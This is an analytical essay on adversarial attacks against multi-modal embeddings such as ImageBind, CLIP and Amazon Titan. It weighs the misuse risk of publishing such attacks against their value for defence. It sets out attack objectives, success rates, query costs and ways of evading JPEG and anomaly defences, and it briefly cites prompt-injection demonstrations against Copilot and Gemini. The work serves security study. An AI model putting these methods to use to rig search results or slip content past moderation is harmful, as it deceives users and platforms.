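# Publishing attacks on multi-modal embeddings: weighing misuse against better defences

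## How multi-modal embeddings work and how they are attacked

A multi-modal embedding is a method of turning images, sounds, text and other kinds of input into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. The term also covers the model that computes the numbers. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots use such models to find the photograph that fits a typed phrase, or the moment in a video archive that answers a question. Security researchers have published several ways of fooling these models, for instance with a picture that looks like one thing to a person but that the model encodes as another. They usually justify publishing these attacks by arguing that it should prompt better defences. But the same papers can help spammers, so authors, reviewers and companies have to decide whether an attack should be published, in how much detail, and who should hear of it first. Those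 decisions depend on what the attacks can do, which some fairly simple geometry explains.

### A shared space for pictures, sounds and words

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which a model computes from an input in such a way that inputs with similar meaning get similar vectors. The component that does this for one kind of input (one *modality*, in the jargon) is an encoder. The lists are long. Google's current commercial model produces 3,072 numbers per input, according to Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*. To compare two vectors u and v, most systems take the cosine of the angle between them:

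cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two vectors have a cosine similarity of 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, which in these systems amounts to being unrelated.

Contrastive training gives the vectors their useful arrangement, and OpenAI's CLIP made the method popular. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step used a batch of N image–text pairs. Matching every image in the batch with every text gives N² combinations, of which only N are real. Training adjusts an image encoder and a text encoder together to raise the similarity of the N real pairs and lower that of the N² − N wrong ones. With their batch size of 32,768, each step contrasts the real pairs with more than a billion wrong ones.

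CLIP handles two modalities. Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023), in *ImageBind*, brought six into one space: images (with video), text, sound, depth maps, thermal images and readings from motion sensors. Data in which all six occur together hardly exist, so they paired each of the other five with images only. For an image vector qᵢ and the vector kᵢ of its partner, training minimises

L = −log [ exp(qᵢ·kᵢ/τ) / ( exp(qᵢ·kᵢ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/τ) ) ]

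where the kⱼ belong to the other, unrelated examples in the batch and τ is a scaling constant. Since sounds move towards matching images, and texts do too, sounds and texts end up near each other although the training data contained no sound–text pair. Girdhar and colleagues call this emergent alignment. It works well enough that ImageBind sorted environmental recordings into 50 classes, using only the written names of the classes, with 66.9% accuracy. Guessing gets under 3%.

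The loss rewards a model for scoring the real pair higher than the wrong ones, and it falls close to zero once the lead is big enough, even if the real pair's own score is low. CLIP's training can multiply similarities by up to 100 before taking the exponential. At that scale, a lead of 0.2 makes the real pair's term e²⁰, or almost half a billion, times as large as a wrong pair's. Training therefore does little to bring the embedding of a dog photograph very close to that of the word "dog", which leaves attackers a lot of room to craft inputs that score higher with the word than a real photograph does.

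Newer products use different models but still place different media in one shared space. Amazon (2025) made its Nova Multimodal Embeddings generally available on 28 October 2025. In its technical report, Amazon describes a single space for text, documents, images, video and audio, and training that includes a contrastive loss. Google's model entered public preview on 10 March 2026, as Choi and Duerig (2026) announced in *Gemini Embedding 2*. It starts from the Gemini language model, but Shanbhogue and colleagues still train it contrastively and use cosine similarity.

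### What systems do with the vectors

In *zero-shot classification*, a developer embeds the names of some classes ("a photo of a wolf", "a photo of a teapot") and gives each incoming picture the label whose vector is nearest. The method is called zero-shot because it needs no training on those particular classes. In *retrieval*, the system stores a gallery of embedded items, embeds the user's query, and returns the items in order of similarity. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents fetched by a search, depends on this step, and both Amazon and Google advertise their embeddings for it. In *generation*, a separate model takes an embedding vector as input and produces a picture or text from it.

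Systems that use multi-modal embeddings have two stages. An encoder θ turns the input x, such as a picture or recording, into a vector θ(x). A downstream task φ then turns that vector into an output φ(θ(x)), without ever receiving the original input.

### Alignment, measured in degrees

How well does an encoder bring related inputs together? The main paper on attacking these models, by Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, uses the mean cosine similarity over a set D of pairs (x, y), with x from one modality and y from another:

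align(D) = (1/|D|) Σ cos(θ(x), θ(y))

This quantity is called the *alignment* of the pairs. Zhang, Jha and colleagues note in their talk slides that it is unrelated to "safety alignment", the project of giving AI systems acceptable goals.

For 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, ImageBind's alignment between the photographs and their correct labels was 0.29, an angle of about 73 degrees. With randomly chosen labels it was 0.09, or about 85 degrees, so a correct label is only about twelve degrees closer than a random one. Classification still works because it selects the nearest label, however far away that label is, and ImageBind picked the right one for 67 of the 100 photographs.

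A further reason for the wide angles is that the embeddings of each modality occupy their own region of the space, which researchers call the modality gap. A later paper, *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024), reports that in ImageBind two random images have an average similarity of 0.292 and two random texts 0.219, but a random image and a random text only 0.014. An image and its own caption average 0.311, so a photograph is on average hardly closer to its own caption than to an unrelated photograph.

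### Adversarial illusions

Zhang, Jha and colleagues asked what happens when somebody deliberately places an input in the wrong part of this space. Zhang, Jha and colleagues presented the answer in August 2024 at USENIX Security, an academic conference on computer security, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award. The attacker starts with an image or a sound x and picks any target y from another modality, for instance a sentence. The attacker then looks for a small change δ, the *perturbation*, that solves

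minimise 1 − cos(θ(x + δ), θ(y)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The first part pulls the vector of the altered input towards the vector of the target. The bound ε keeps the alteration small enough that a person sees or hears almost no difference. For images, the usual bound in this literature is 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness. The altered input, x + δ, is an *adversarial illusion*. In one of the paper's examples, a recording of a barking dog takes on the vector of the text "A classical concert" but still sounds like a dog to a listener.

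This is easiest in the white-box setting, where the attacker has the encoder's complete internals, as anyone does for an open model. The attacker can then compute whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would bring the two vectors closer, and adjust the image accordingly. This procedure is standard in earlier work on fooling image classifiers, but the objective is new and does not involve a classifier or any other downstream task.

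On ImageBind, with the 16-step bound, illusions reached an average similarity of 0.96 with their targets, an angle of about 17 degrees, compared with about 73 degrees for genuine photographs of the target. Even when Zhang, Jha and colleagues let each pixel change by only one step out of 255, the average similarity was 0.57, or about 55 degrees. The illusions match the text much better than genuine photographs do because contrastive training never brought the photographs very close to the text.

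The attack carries over to every task built on the encoder because, if θ(x + δ) is almost equal to θ(y), then φ(θ(x + δ)) will be close to φ(θ(y)) for more or less any φ that treats similar vectors similarly. The attacker does not use φ and need not know that it exists, so an application written next year on the same encoder will be vulnerable too. The application need not even accept inputs in the target's modality. Zhang, Jha and colleagues give the example of an accessibility tool that describes images aloud. Although the tool has no text input, an attacker can choose a sentence as the target and give the tool an image aligned with it.

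### The white-box experiments

To measure success, Zhang, Jha and colleagues drew 100 random examples from each of four datasets: ImageNet, AudioSet (sounds with labels), AudioCaps (sounds with captions) and LLVIP (street scenes in ordinary and thermal images). They then shuffled the pairs so that the attack had to match each input to a randomly assigned target. This rules out convenient targets and makes the task harder than causing just any error. They tested ImageBind and AudioCLIP, another open model, which handles images, sound and text.

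The table gives the ImageBind results for tasks solved by picking the nearest vector. "Tight" means a bound of 1 brightness step for images and 0.005 for sound, on the paper's scale. "Loose" means 16 steps and 0.05.

| Task | Correct answers, no attack | Attack success, tight bound | Attack success, loose bound | Alignment of true pairs | Alignment of illusions, loose bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
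| Image classification | 67% | 93% | 100% | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Thermal classification | 68% | 39% | 100% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Sound classification | 23% | 13% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Sound retrieval | 13% | 1% | 99% | 0.21 | 0.86 |

A hundred examples per dataset is not many, but a hundred successes in a hundred trials puts the true success rate above roughly 97% with 95% confidence, and more precision hardly matters. The "no attack" column shows that ImageBind is mediocre at labelling unmodified sounds, yet it almost always gives modified sounds the label the attacker wants. The sound results also show that emergent alignment does not prevent the attack, since ImageBind was never trained on sound–text pairs.

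The thermal test has only two labels, "Person" and "Street", and images were already misclassified 32% of the time without any attack, so 39% at the tight bound is a small increase. From 8 steps upward, every thermal image of a person was classified as a street and vice versa. Sound on ImageBind resists very small perturbations, but on AudioCLIP attacks at the tight bound succeeded 93% of the time in classification and 90% in retrieval. The fragility of a given pair of modalities therefore seems to vary between encoders.

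Generation is a harder test, because the vector has to contain enough information to produce a picture or a text. Zhang, Jha and colleagues passed image illusions to BindDiffusion, a model that generates pictures from ImageBind vectors, and had a separate classifier label the results. The attacker's target was the top label for 64% of the generated pictures and among the top five for 92%. For pictures generated from the vectors of unaltered photographs, the correct label came first only 42% of the time and was in the top five 64% of the time. When the same classifier was given the illusions directly, it assigned 77% of them their original label, compared with 85% before the perturbation. So the illusions are fairly specific to the encoder they were made for, and they mostly fail against a model that computes its own representation.

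For text, they aligned thermal images with the phrase "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT, a chatbot built on ImageBind, what each image contained. GPT-4o then judged whether the answers described anything unsafe. None of the answers for the original images did, compared with 68% for the illusions, according to the paper's table and the slides (the running text gives 64%). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because PandaGPT handles ImageBind's thermal vectors poorly and the experiment therefore used the encoder for ordinary images. "Anything unsafe" is also a broad criterion for such a specific target phrase.

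### How far "every task" goes

The paper claims that illusions compromise all current and future tasks on an embedding. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) tested whether this holds equally across tasks. They attacked 350 photographs on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, using twice the usual bound and the alignment objective alone. The attack succeeded against classification in every case. But captions from two models that write a description from the vector matched the target 44% and 56% of the time, even though the target needed only to rank among the ten best-fitting classes out of 1,000. Captions of unaltered images matched the target about 2% of the time.

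Raising an illusion's similarity to its target did not reliably make the attack more successful. On ImageBind, captioning success was 48% at a similarity of 0.6 and 45% at 0.7, which with 100 images is best read as no change. Illusions did better when their vectors stayed nearer to the region that image vectors normally occupy. At the same similarity of 0.7, these succeeded in 56% of captions instead of 45%, and in 90% of generated pictures instead of 81%. A plausible explanation is that a captioning model has learned from vectors of real images and handles vectors from the middle of the text region unpredictably. Tasks that pick the nearest vector avoid this problem, because the target only has to be closer than the other candidates.

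An illusion made for one phrase may also work poorly for other phrasings. In *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made an illusion for the query "A photo of an elephant". It ranked first for that exact query but much lower for "A walking elephant". They explain that when an illusion matches one phrase's vector, its success on other phrasings is limited by how typical that phrase is of them. Users word their own queries, and a moderation system's class descriptions are usually private, so an attacker who must guess the wording will do worse than the benchmark suggests. They also found that simple outlier detectors rank these illusions among the most suspicious items.

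### Adversarial hubs

An illusion uses its whole perturbation to match a single target. In a search system, an attacker can instead try to make one item turn up for nearly everybody. The abstract for a UMass (2025) seminar by Tingwei Zhang, first author of both papers, presents the two attacks as parts of one line of work.

High-dimensional spaces contain *natural hubs*, points that happen to lie near a great many others without any relation in meaning. They are an old nuisance in information retrieval. Zhang, Suya and colleagues showed how to make one on purpose. The attacker takes any picture or sound g, such as an advertisement, and a sample of n typical queries, and computes the average direction c of the query vectors:

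c = (1/n) Σ θ(qᵢ)/‖θ(qᵢ)‖

The attacker then creates an *adversarial hub* by solving the illusion problem with c in place of the single target, again keeping the perturbation within a bound.

One point can be closer to thousands of unrelated queries than the right answers are, because the right answers are not very close. In ImageBind, the centre of the text queries has an average similarity of 0.454 with the individual queries. This is about what geometry predicts. If unit vectors have an average pairwise similarity of s, their centre has an average similarity of √s with them, and for these queries s is 0.219, which gives 0.47. A perturbed image cannot quite reach the centre, but its average similarity with the queries is 0.392, compared with 0.311 between an image and its own caption.

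For the main test, Zhang, Suya and colleagues used MS COCO, with a gallery of 5,000 images and 25,000 captions as queries. They built each hub from 100 random captions, 0.4% of the total. On ImageBind, the hub was the top result for 21,136 queries, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub. Across 100 separately generated hubs, the average share of queries captured was 85%. Adding a hub to the gallery reduced the share of queries for which the correct image came first from 48.4% to 10.9%. The share with the correct image in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one hub takes up one place. A hub therefore does severe damage when a system acts on the first result, but has little effect when a person scans a page of results.

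The attack worked less well in other settings. Sound hubs came first for 52% of text queries on ImageBind. When the queries were images, an image hub came first for only 5.5%, though it reached the top ten for 88%. Images lie close to other images, which makes it harder for the hub to rank first. In the most resistant case, the hub beat the most common natural hub by a factor of only 1.9. Success also depended on the queries used to build the hub. Hubs built from the captions of a video dataset came first for 36% of the MS COCO queries, and hubs built from a bird dataset came first for under 5%.

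An attacker can also target a topic. Hubs made for queries containing a chosen word ranked first for 29% of those queries and almost never appeared for others. Hubs made for a cluster of related queries, such as ones about outdoor adventure, ranked first for all of them, but also for 8.6% of unrelated queries. Targeting a topic is probably more useful to a seller who wants to reach people shopping for one kind of product, and it attracts less attention.

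### Why these papers raise the dual-use question

*Dual-use research* is research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. Attacks on embeddings fit this definition closely, because a company that wants to know how far a small perturbation can move its vectors has to solve the same minimisation problem as an attacker who wants to move them. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classes the shared embedding space as a critical vulnerability and uses illusions as its example. Both developers and attackers can learn from this where models are weak.

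Both teams state a defensive purpose, and both released their code and models. Both also tried their attacks on commercial systems. Illusions succeeded less often there than on open encoders, while hubs in an image-to-image search did about as well as in the benchmark for that task. Misuse is plausible, as Zhang, Suya and colleagues say people would profit from pushing their own content up the rankings in music streaming, online retail and social media.

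Later work has built on this research for both defence and attack. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) offers a tool for finding hubs in a database, and Amazon reports testing Nova against people who perturb inputs or indexed data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that illusions depend on exact wording and stand out to detectors, then published an attack that is less sensitive to wording and harder to detect. Sawai and Zhou also analysed where illusions fail, then presented a method that fails less often.

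## Estimating what an attacker gains from a published attack

The harm a published attack can do depends on its *uplift*, which is what an attacker can do with the paper but not without it. The success rates in a paper's main table are a poor guide to uplift because they often assume access that few attackers have and leave out what older methods could already achieve. To estimate uplift, an author or reviewer has to work out what access and resources the attack requires, how often it works, what harm follows from a success, and what was already public.

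Most of this fits into a small sum. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth v to the attacker, then the average gain per attempt is

g = p·v − c

An attacker's expected gain per attempt is g = pv − c, where p is the probability of success, v is the value of a success to the attacker, and c is the cost of an attempt. The attack is worthwhile only if v is larger than c/p, the expected cost per success. Uplift is g for the published attack minus g for the best method the attacker already had, which might be an older attack or just a false caption. Researchers can measure p and c in a laboratory but can seldom measure v, and most disagreements about the danger of these papers arise from different guesses about v.

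### The access an attacker needs

Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested illusions made by four kinds of attacker. A *white-box* attacker has the whole encoder. A *transfer* attacker cannot use the encoder under attack, and prepares the illusion on another, open model (a surrogate) in the hope that it will work on both. A *query-only* attacker has no surrogate but can send pictures to the encoder and get vectors back, as any paying customer of an embedding service can. This attacker makes small random changes to a picture and keeps those that bring its vector closer to the chosen text's. A *hybrid* attacker does the same but starts from an illusion prepared on surrogates.

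The table shows how often a classifier gave the picture the attacker's label, with the usual bound of 16 brightness steps.

| Position | What the attacker can use | Encoder under attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The encoder's internals | ImageBind / AudioCLIP | 100% / 100% |
| Transfer, same architecture | One related open model | ImageBind / AudioCLIP | 100% / 88% |
| Transfer, different architecture | One unlike open model | ImageBind / AudioCLIP | 0% / 0–1% |
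| Query-only | The vectors it returns | ImageBind / AudioCLIP / Titan | 98% / 100% / 30% |
| Hybrid | Open models and the vectors it returns | Titan | 42% |

Whether an illusion transferred to another model depended almost entirely on architecture. Some versions of CLIP use a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates them to each other. Others use ResNet-50, an older design that slides filters across the picture. ImageBind extends a transformer version, and AudioCLIP extends a ResNet-50 version. Illusions made on one kind of model almost never worked on the other.

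Zhang, Jha and colleagues then prepared each illusion on both kinds of CLIP at once, and the same pictures fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90% of the time. They suggest that "universal" illusions, which work on many embeddings, may be possible. The experiment is weak evidence for that, since each target encoder was closely related to one of the surrogates. ImageBind even keeps the visual encoder of the transformer version of CLIP, and the two models did almost equally well on ordinary queries in the hub experiments. The AudioCLIP result comes from a partly trained copy of the model, and illusions did not transfer to the finished one.

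Hubs transferred between models even less reliably than illusions. Zhang, Suya and colleagues attacked each of four models with hubs built on the other three. The hubs ranked first for about 77% of queries on ImageBind and 76% on its twin, but for only 0.2% on AudioCLIP and 0.1% on the ResNet version of CLIP, even though those last two models are also related and illusions had transferred between them. A hub has to outrank thousands of images for thousands of queries, which probably leaves less room for the error introduced by switching models.

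Zhang, Suya and colleagues reply that a few encoders dominate real deployments, so attackers can often guess the right architecture. That is reasonable for a website that runs an open CLIP model, but less so for one that rents a proprietary embedding. Transfer methods have also improved. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that images prepared on a set of open models succeeded against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 between 54% and 73% of the time, compared with 23% to 58% for a strong earlier method. These are chatbots, not embedding services, but the improvement suggests that the zeros in the table may not be permanent.

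The query-only figures for open models look almost as good as the white-box ones, but the illusions are of much lower quality. Because queries cost money, Zhang, Jha and colleagues stopped each search once the picture got the wanted label. On ImageBind, the illusions' average similarity to the target was then only 0.26, slightly below a genuine photograph's, while white-box illusions reached 0.96. None of the pictures generated from the query-only vectors had the target as their top label. When every search ran to 100,000 queries, the similarity rose to 0.37 and 38% of the generated pictures had the target as their top label.

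### The price of fooling Amazon Titan

Amazon's Titan Multimodal Embeddings is a commercial service that places text, images and combinations of the two in one space, according to AWS's *Amazon Titan Multimodal Embeddings G1 model*. Zhang, Jha and colleagues attacked it with 50 images, knowing nothing about its internals. An attack using only queries produced the attacker's label for 15 images (30%), and the hybrid attack did so for 21 (42%). Without any queries, hardly any illusions worked. The paper reports 3%, which is impossible with 50 images, so the number was presumably one or two.

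Amazon charged $0.00006 per image at the time. The hybrid attack used 18,019 queries per image on average, which comes to $108.11 per 100 images. The cost per success is therefore

18,019 × $0.00006 / 0.42 ≈ $2.57

The same calculation for the query-only attack, with 20,919 queries and a 30% success rate, gives $4.18.

Both figures assume that the average includes failed attempts, but it may not. The experiment allowed up to 100,000 queries per image, and 58% of the hybrid attempts failed. If every failure had run to the limit, the average would have been at least 58,000 queries. So either the failures ended early or the average covers only the successes. If it covers only the successes and every failure ran to the limit, each success costs $9.37 with the hybrid attack and $15.26 with queries alone.

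Even $15 would not deter anyone with a commercial motive. The attacker can check each picture against the service before uploading it anywhere, so failures cost money but do not expose the attacker. A finished illusion can then go on every site that uses the same embedding. The cost does depend on the vendor's prices, however. Zhang, Jha and colleagues quote $0.0025 per image for a Google embedding. If an attack on it needed as many queries and worked as often, each success would cost at least $107.

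The illusions paper's cost estimate also leaves out labour. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers on attacking and defending machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human work, so the illusions paper does better than most by giving a price at all. They also looked at a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors, where the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. The extra working time needed to reduce queries may be worth more than the queries saved.

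With only 50 images, the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 29% to 56% for 21 successes in 50, and from 19% to 44% for 15 in 50. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the interval for the 12-point difference runs from about −7 to +31 points. The hybrid method may well be better on Titan, but this experiment is too small to show that firmly. The results do show that an outsider who pays for access could get a closed commercial embedding to mislabel a substantial share of pictures. Those illusions had an average similarity of 0.42 with their targets, below the 0.47 of genuine pairs, so judging by the ImageBind results, they would probably do badly against tasks that generate text or pictures.

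### A hub in Pinecone's image search

Pinecone, which sells a database for storing and searching vectors, published an example application that uses a proprietary variant of CLIP to find pictures similar to a given one. Zhang, Suya and colleagues built hubs on an open CLIP model, added them one at a time to a gallery of 200 bird photographs, and searched it with 5,724 other bird photographs. In this pure transfer attack, the attacker can upload a picture but does not query the encoder.

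On average, a hub was the top result for 7.5% of searches and among the top five for 31.7%. A picture ranked at random among 201 would come first 0.5% of the time and reach the top five 2.5% of the time, so the hubs did about 13 to 15 times better than chance. White-box hubs on the same birds came first no more often on some open models, but they reached the top five for 45% to 62% of searches. Ordinary users would hardly have noticed the attack, since the right species came first for 25.4% of searches before it and 24.5% after.

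The small gallery helps the attacker, because in a shop with a million products a hub would compete with far more items for each place in the search results. Building the hubs from the same kind of photographs that people then search with also helps. The target was a tutorial program, so the result is evidence about the program's encoder more than about Pinecone's database, which ranks whatever vectors its customers store.

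An attacker who only cares about one topic may need to know less about users. With white-box access to ImageBind, Zhang, Suya and colleagues built topic hubs from the captions of three datasets other than MS COCO. The hubs ranked first for 72% to 97% of the MS COCO queries in the matching cluster. But the researchers used those same queries to define the clusters, so an attacker without them would probably do somewhat worse.

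### From wrong results to actual harm

All of these numbers measure wrong labels and wrong search results in tests. The two teams infer the harms they warn about from these results. Zhang, Jha and colleagues write that illusions could push manipulated content into search results and recommendations, hide dangerous material from automated detection, or raise false alarms about harmless material. Zhang, Suya and colleagues add spam, rigged product searches and misinformation on social media. These harms are plausible, but neither team tested a perturbed picture on a working moderation service or a real shop. The closest they came was the PandaGPT experiment with thermal images.

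A real system has more parts than the encoder. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that academic studies often test models in isolation, but companies use them inside larger pipelines. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. A spammer has to pass all four layers, often without feedback on what went wrong.

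Suppose the other layers stop half of the illusions that fool the embedding. The attacker's success rate, p, then halves and the cost per success doubles, to between $5 and $19 at the Titan prices, which is still very little. Blocking the account behind a failed attempt protects a platform more, because the cost of each attempt, c, then includes the price of a new account and the loss of any reputation the old one had.

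The value of a successful attack varies just as much. A seller whose advertisement appears under every search for camping gear profits from many customers with one picture, so a mediocre success rate is enough. Someone who wants to get a prohibited picture past a filter needs that particular picture to pass, but can prepare new versions until one does. It is harder to see who would gain from false alarms, apart from people who want to harass somebody or overload human moderators.

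### Evidence of use by real attackers

If these attacks were worth the trouble, attackers should be using them. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no cases that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector had been unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small subset and found tricks that they say have been around for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces the counts for 100 pages, including 25 that altered the styling of the company's name and 11 that stretched the logo.

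Microsoft's security testers came to a similar view from the attacking side. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), they report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. (Gradients are what a white-box attacker computes to decide how to adjust each pixel.)

The lack of cases proves little, because an incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and a successful illusion looks like an ordinary picture. Even an investigator who has found a suspicious item can hardly establish how the attacker made it without asking the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues admit this, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

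Whether an attacker can compute gradients is also too narrow a test here. The query-only attack on Titan doesn't use them; it makes random changes and compares vectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes the same point about malware, where an attacker could try random variations of a file and keep the best.

Publications from 2025 and 2026 have not added a confirmed case. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of any concrete evidence. *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, by a team mostly from Cisco, lists "real-world attack incidents". In one, the security firm Zenity Labs used a single document to make Microsoft 365 Copilot give false answers. In another, Noma Security used instructions in a shared Google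 document to make Google's Gemini search leak private emails. Both were demonstrations by security researchers that used text documents rather than perturbed images or sounds.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) found this problem throughout the literature on supposedly real attacks, including the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some cases, academics attacked real products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. The Titan experiment would also fit this description.

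Predictions that criminals would soon use these attacks have not come true so far. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers* (2021) reported no known use of perturbations by image spammers but called it "highly likely" in the near future. Five years later, none of these works documents a case. Attackers evidently have easier methods that work. This supports a low estimate of uplift for now, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which more search and moderation depend on embeddings alone.

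### What was already public

Zhang, Jha and colleagues say that they use standard techniques, and their references support this. The white-box method comes from a 2018 paper on defending image classifiers. The use of several surrogates dates from 2017, and both the random search and the idea of starting it from a transferred example date from 2020. Earlier teams had already attacked image embeddings and visual chatbots. The new parts were the objective and the proof that the attack works on a commercial service.

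For a specialist, then, the paper probably saved time more than it provided a new ability. *Laundering AI Authority* supports this. It reports hundreds of attacks with altered images, meant to make AI models misidentify people or let sexual content through, with success rates from 22% to 100% across six models. The attacks needed only basic techniques that researchers had known for over a decade, so withholding one more paper would not have made those techniques unavailable.

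The paper still gives attackers some help. Without it, an attacker would have had to guess that a few dollars' worth of queries might be enough to fool Titan, and might have spent weeks on approaches that fail. People who could not have put the attack together themselves gain more, particularly from working code. But even code covers only part of what a criminal business needs. In a post reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without recognisable marks, rather than optimising an adversarial example.

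The hub paper arguably added more to what attackers could already do. An earlier method for making audio hubs did not suit modern neural encoders and required the attacker to have natural hubs. Zhang, Suya and colleagues removed both limits. Aiming at the average query also takes less computation than matching many queries one by one, and using more than 100 samples helped little on ImageBind.

The uplift from a published attack changes as other attacks appear. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes a way of getting text into search results and tests it on eight embedding models, some of them proprietary, at a cost it calls practically cheap. When people searched for text with an image on an open CLIP model, a few added words gave near-perfect retrieval. An attacker who can post text to a site now has an alternative that needs no perturbed picture. Anyone deciding today whether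 to publish a refinement of the illusions paper should include this method when estimating uplift, although an estimate made in 2023 could not have done so.

### Commercial embeddings since Titan

Amazon now sells the newer Nova embeddings, but customers can apparently still use Titan's multimodal embedding. In November 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* did not list it among models due for retirement or already withdrawn. Google, Cohere and TwelveLabs sell competing embeddings, and Amazon compares Nova with all of them on search accuracy.

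Much less information is available about attacks on the newer models, and nobody seems to have published success rates for illusions or hubs against Nova or Gemini Embedding 2. Amazon's service card for Nova, a public description of the model and its limits, mentions manual red-teaming (testers trying to make the model fail) in general terms. Under "Robustness" it lists only standard benchmarks for text, images, documents, video and sound, which measure how well the model handles ordinary material. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) attacked Gemini and Cohere embeddings to recover what an image showed from its vector alone, which is a privacy problem.

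The Titan figures may not hold for these models. Zhang, Jha and colleagues suspected that Titan is partly based on CLIP, which would have made their surrogates more effective against it, though they also thought the hybrid method might work on unrelated embeddings. Gemini Embedding 2 starts from a language model and may have little in common with any open CLIP. The query-only attack doesn't depend on such similarity, so its 30% on Titan is the best available guess for a new closed embedding, although that figure is uncertain because it comes from only 50 images.

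## Checking whether published attacks lead to stronger embeddings

Researchers who publish attacks usually claim that doing so is beneficial as well as harmless. Zhang, Jha and colleagues justify their analysis entirely on the grounds that it helps people build more robust embeddings and motivates research on defences. Anyone can check this claim against what defenders have done since.

For a published attack to make embeddings stronger, defenders have to learn of it, which should show in their citations. They then have to use something from it, such as its code or its perturbed images, to build or test a defence. That defence has to withstand an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Finally, companies have to adopt the defence before anyone who uses a commercial embedding is safer. Four defences that appeared between May 2025 and February 2026 can be checked against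 these steps. The illusions paper also examined some countermeasures of its own.

### The countermeasures in the illusions paper

JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and an illusion consists largely of such detail. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues compressed their illusions before encoding them, the success rate in classification fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP. They then added an approximation of JPEG to the optimisation to find perturbations that would survive compression. These adapted illusions succeeded after compression 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP.

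The adapted attack was somewhat weaker. On ImageBind, its illusions had an average similarity of 0.40 with their targets after JPEG compression, while the ordinary illusions in the same experiment had 0.77 without compression. A similarity of 0.40 is plenty for picking the nearest label, since genuine photographs reach only about 0.29, but generation needs a higher similarity. In the query-only experiment, illusions with a similarity of 0.37 determined the top label of only 38% of the generated pictures. JPEG may therefore still partly protect systems that generate text or pictures, but the paper tests the adapted illusions only on classification.

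Another countermeasure checks for anomalies by comparing an image's vector with those of slightly blurred, flipped or recoloured copies. On ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for ordinary photographs but only 0.37 for illusions, because small changes to the picture disrupt the perturbation. Illusions built to survive JPEG scored 0.78, and Zhang, Jha and colleagues conclude that these illusions defeat this defence too, since their scores overlap with those of ordinary photographs.

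That conclusion is a little too strong. If the scores follow a bell curve with the reported spreads, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary photographs would still catch about 44% of the adapted illusions on ImageBind and about 86% on AudioCLIP. But the attack had been adapted to JPEG and not to the detector, so an attacker who optimised against the detector would probably evade it more often.

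Zhang, Jha and colleagues also discuss *certified robustness*, a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input smaller than δ can move its embedding by more than γ. They argue that no value of δ is right. They measure a change by the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and show a picture that still looks the same after a change larger than 0.3, and one that looks different after a change smaller than 0.3. An attacker can therefore make a harmless-looking change that the guarantee does not cover if δ is below 0.3, while a δ above 0.3 forces the encoder to give similar embeddings to pictures that mean different things.

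This rules out a perfect bound, but a smaller one could still be useful. A change of 0.3 is about 77 brightness steps out of 255, and the illusions in the main experiments used at most 32. A guarantee that covered 16 steps would rule out the standard attack and force the attacker to find larger changes that people still wouldn't notice. The harder problem is that genuine pairs are so far apart that an illusion only has to exceed a similarity of about 0.29, so even a modest shift that the guarantee permits might be enough.

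The last countermeasure in the paper is *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on perturbed inputs so that it learns to handle them correctly. Zhang, Jha and colleagues did not test it, but two later teams did. Zhang, Jha and colleagues expected it to reduce the accuracy of multi-modal embeddings significantly, partly because data that link several modalities are scarce.

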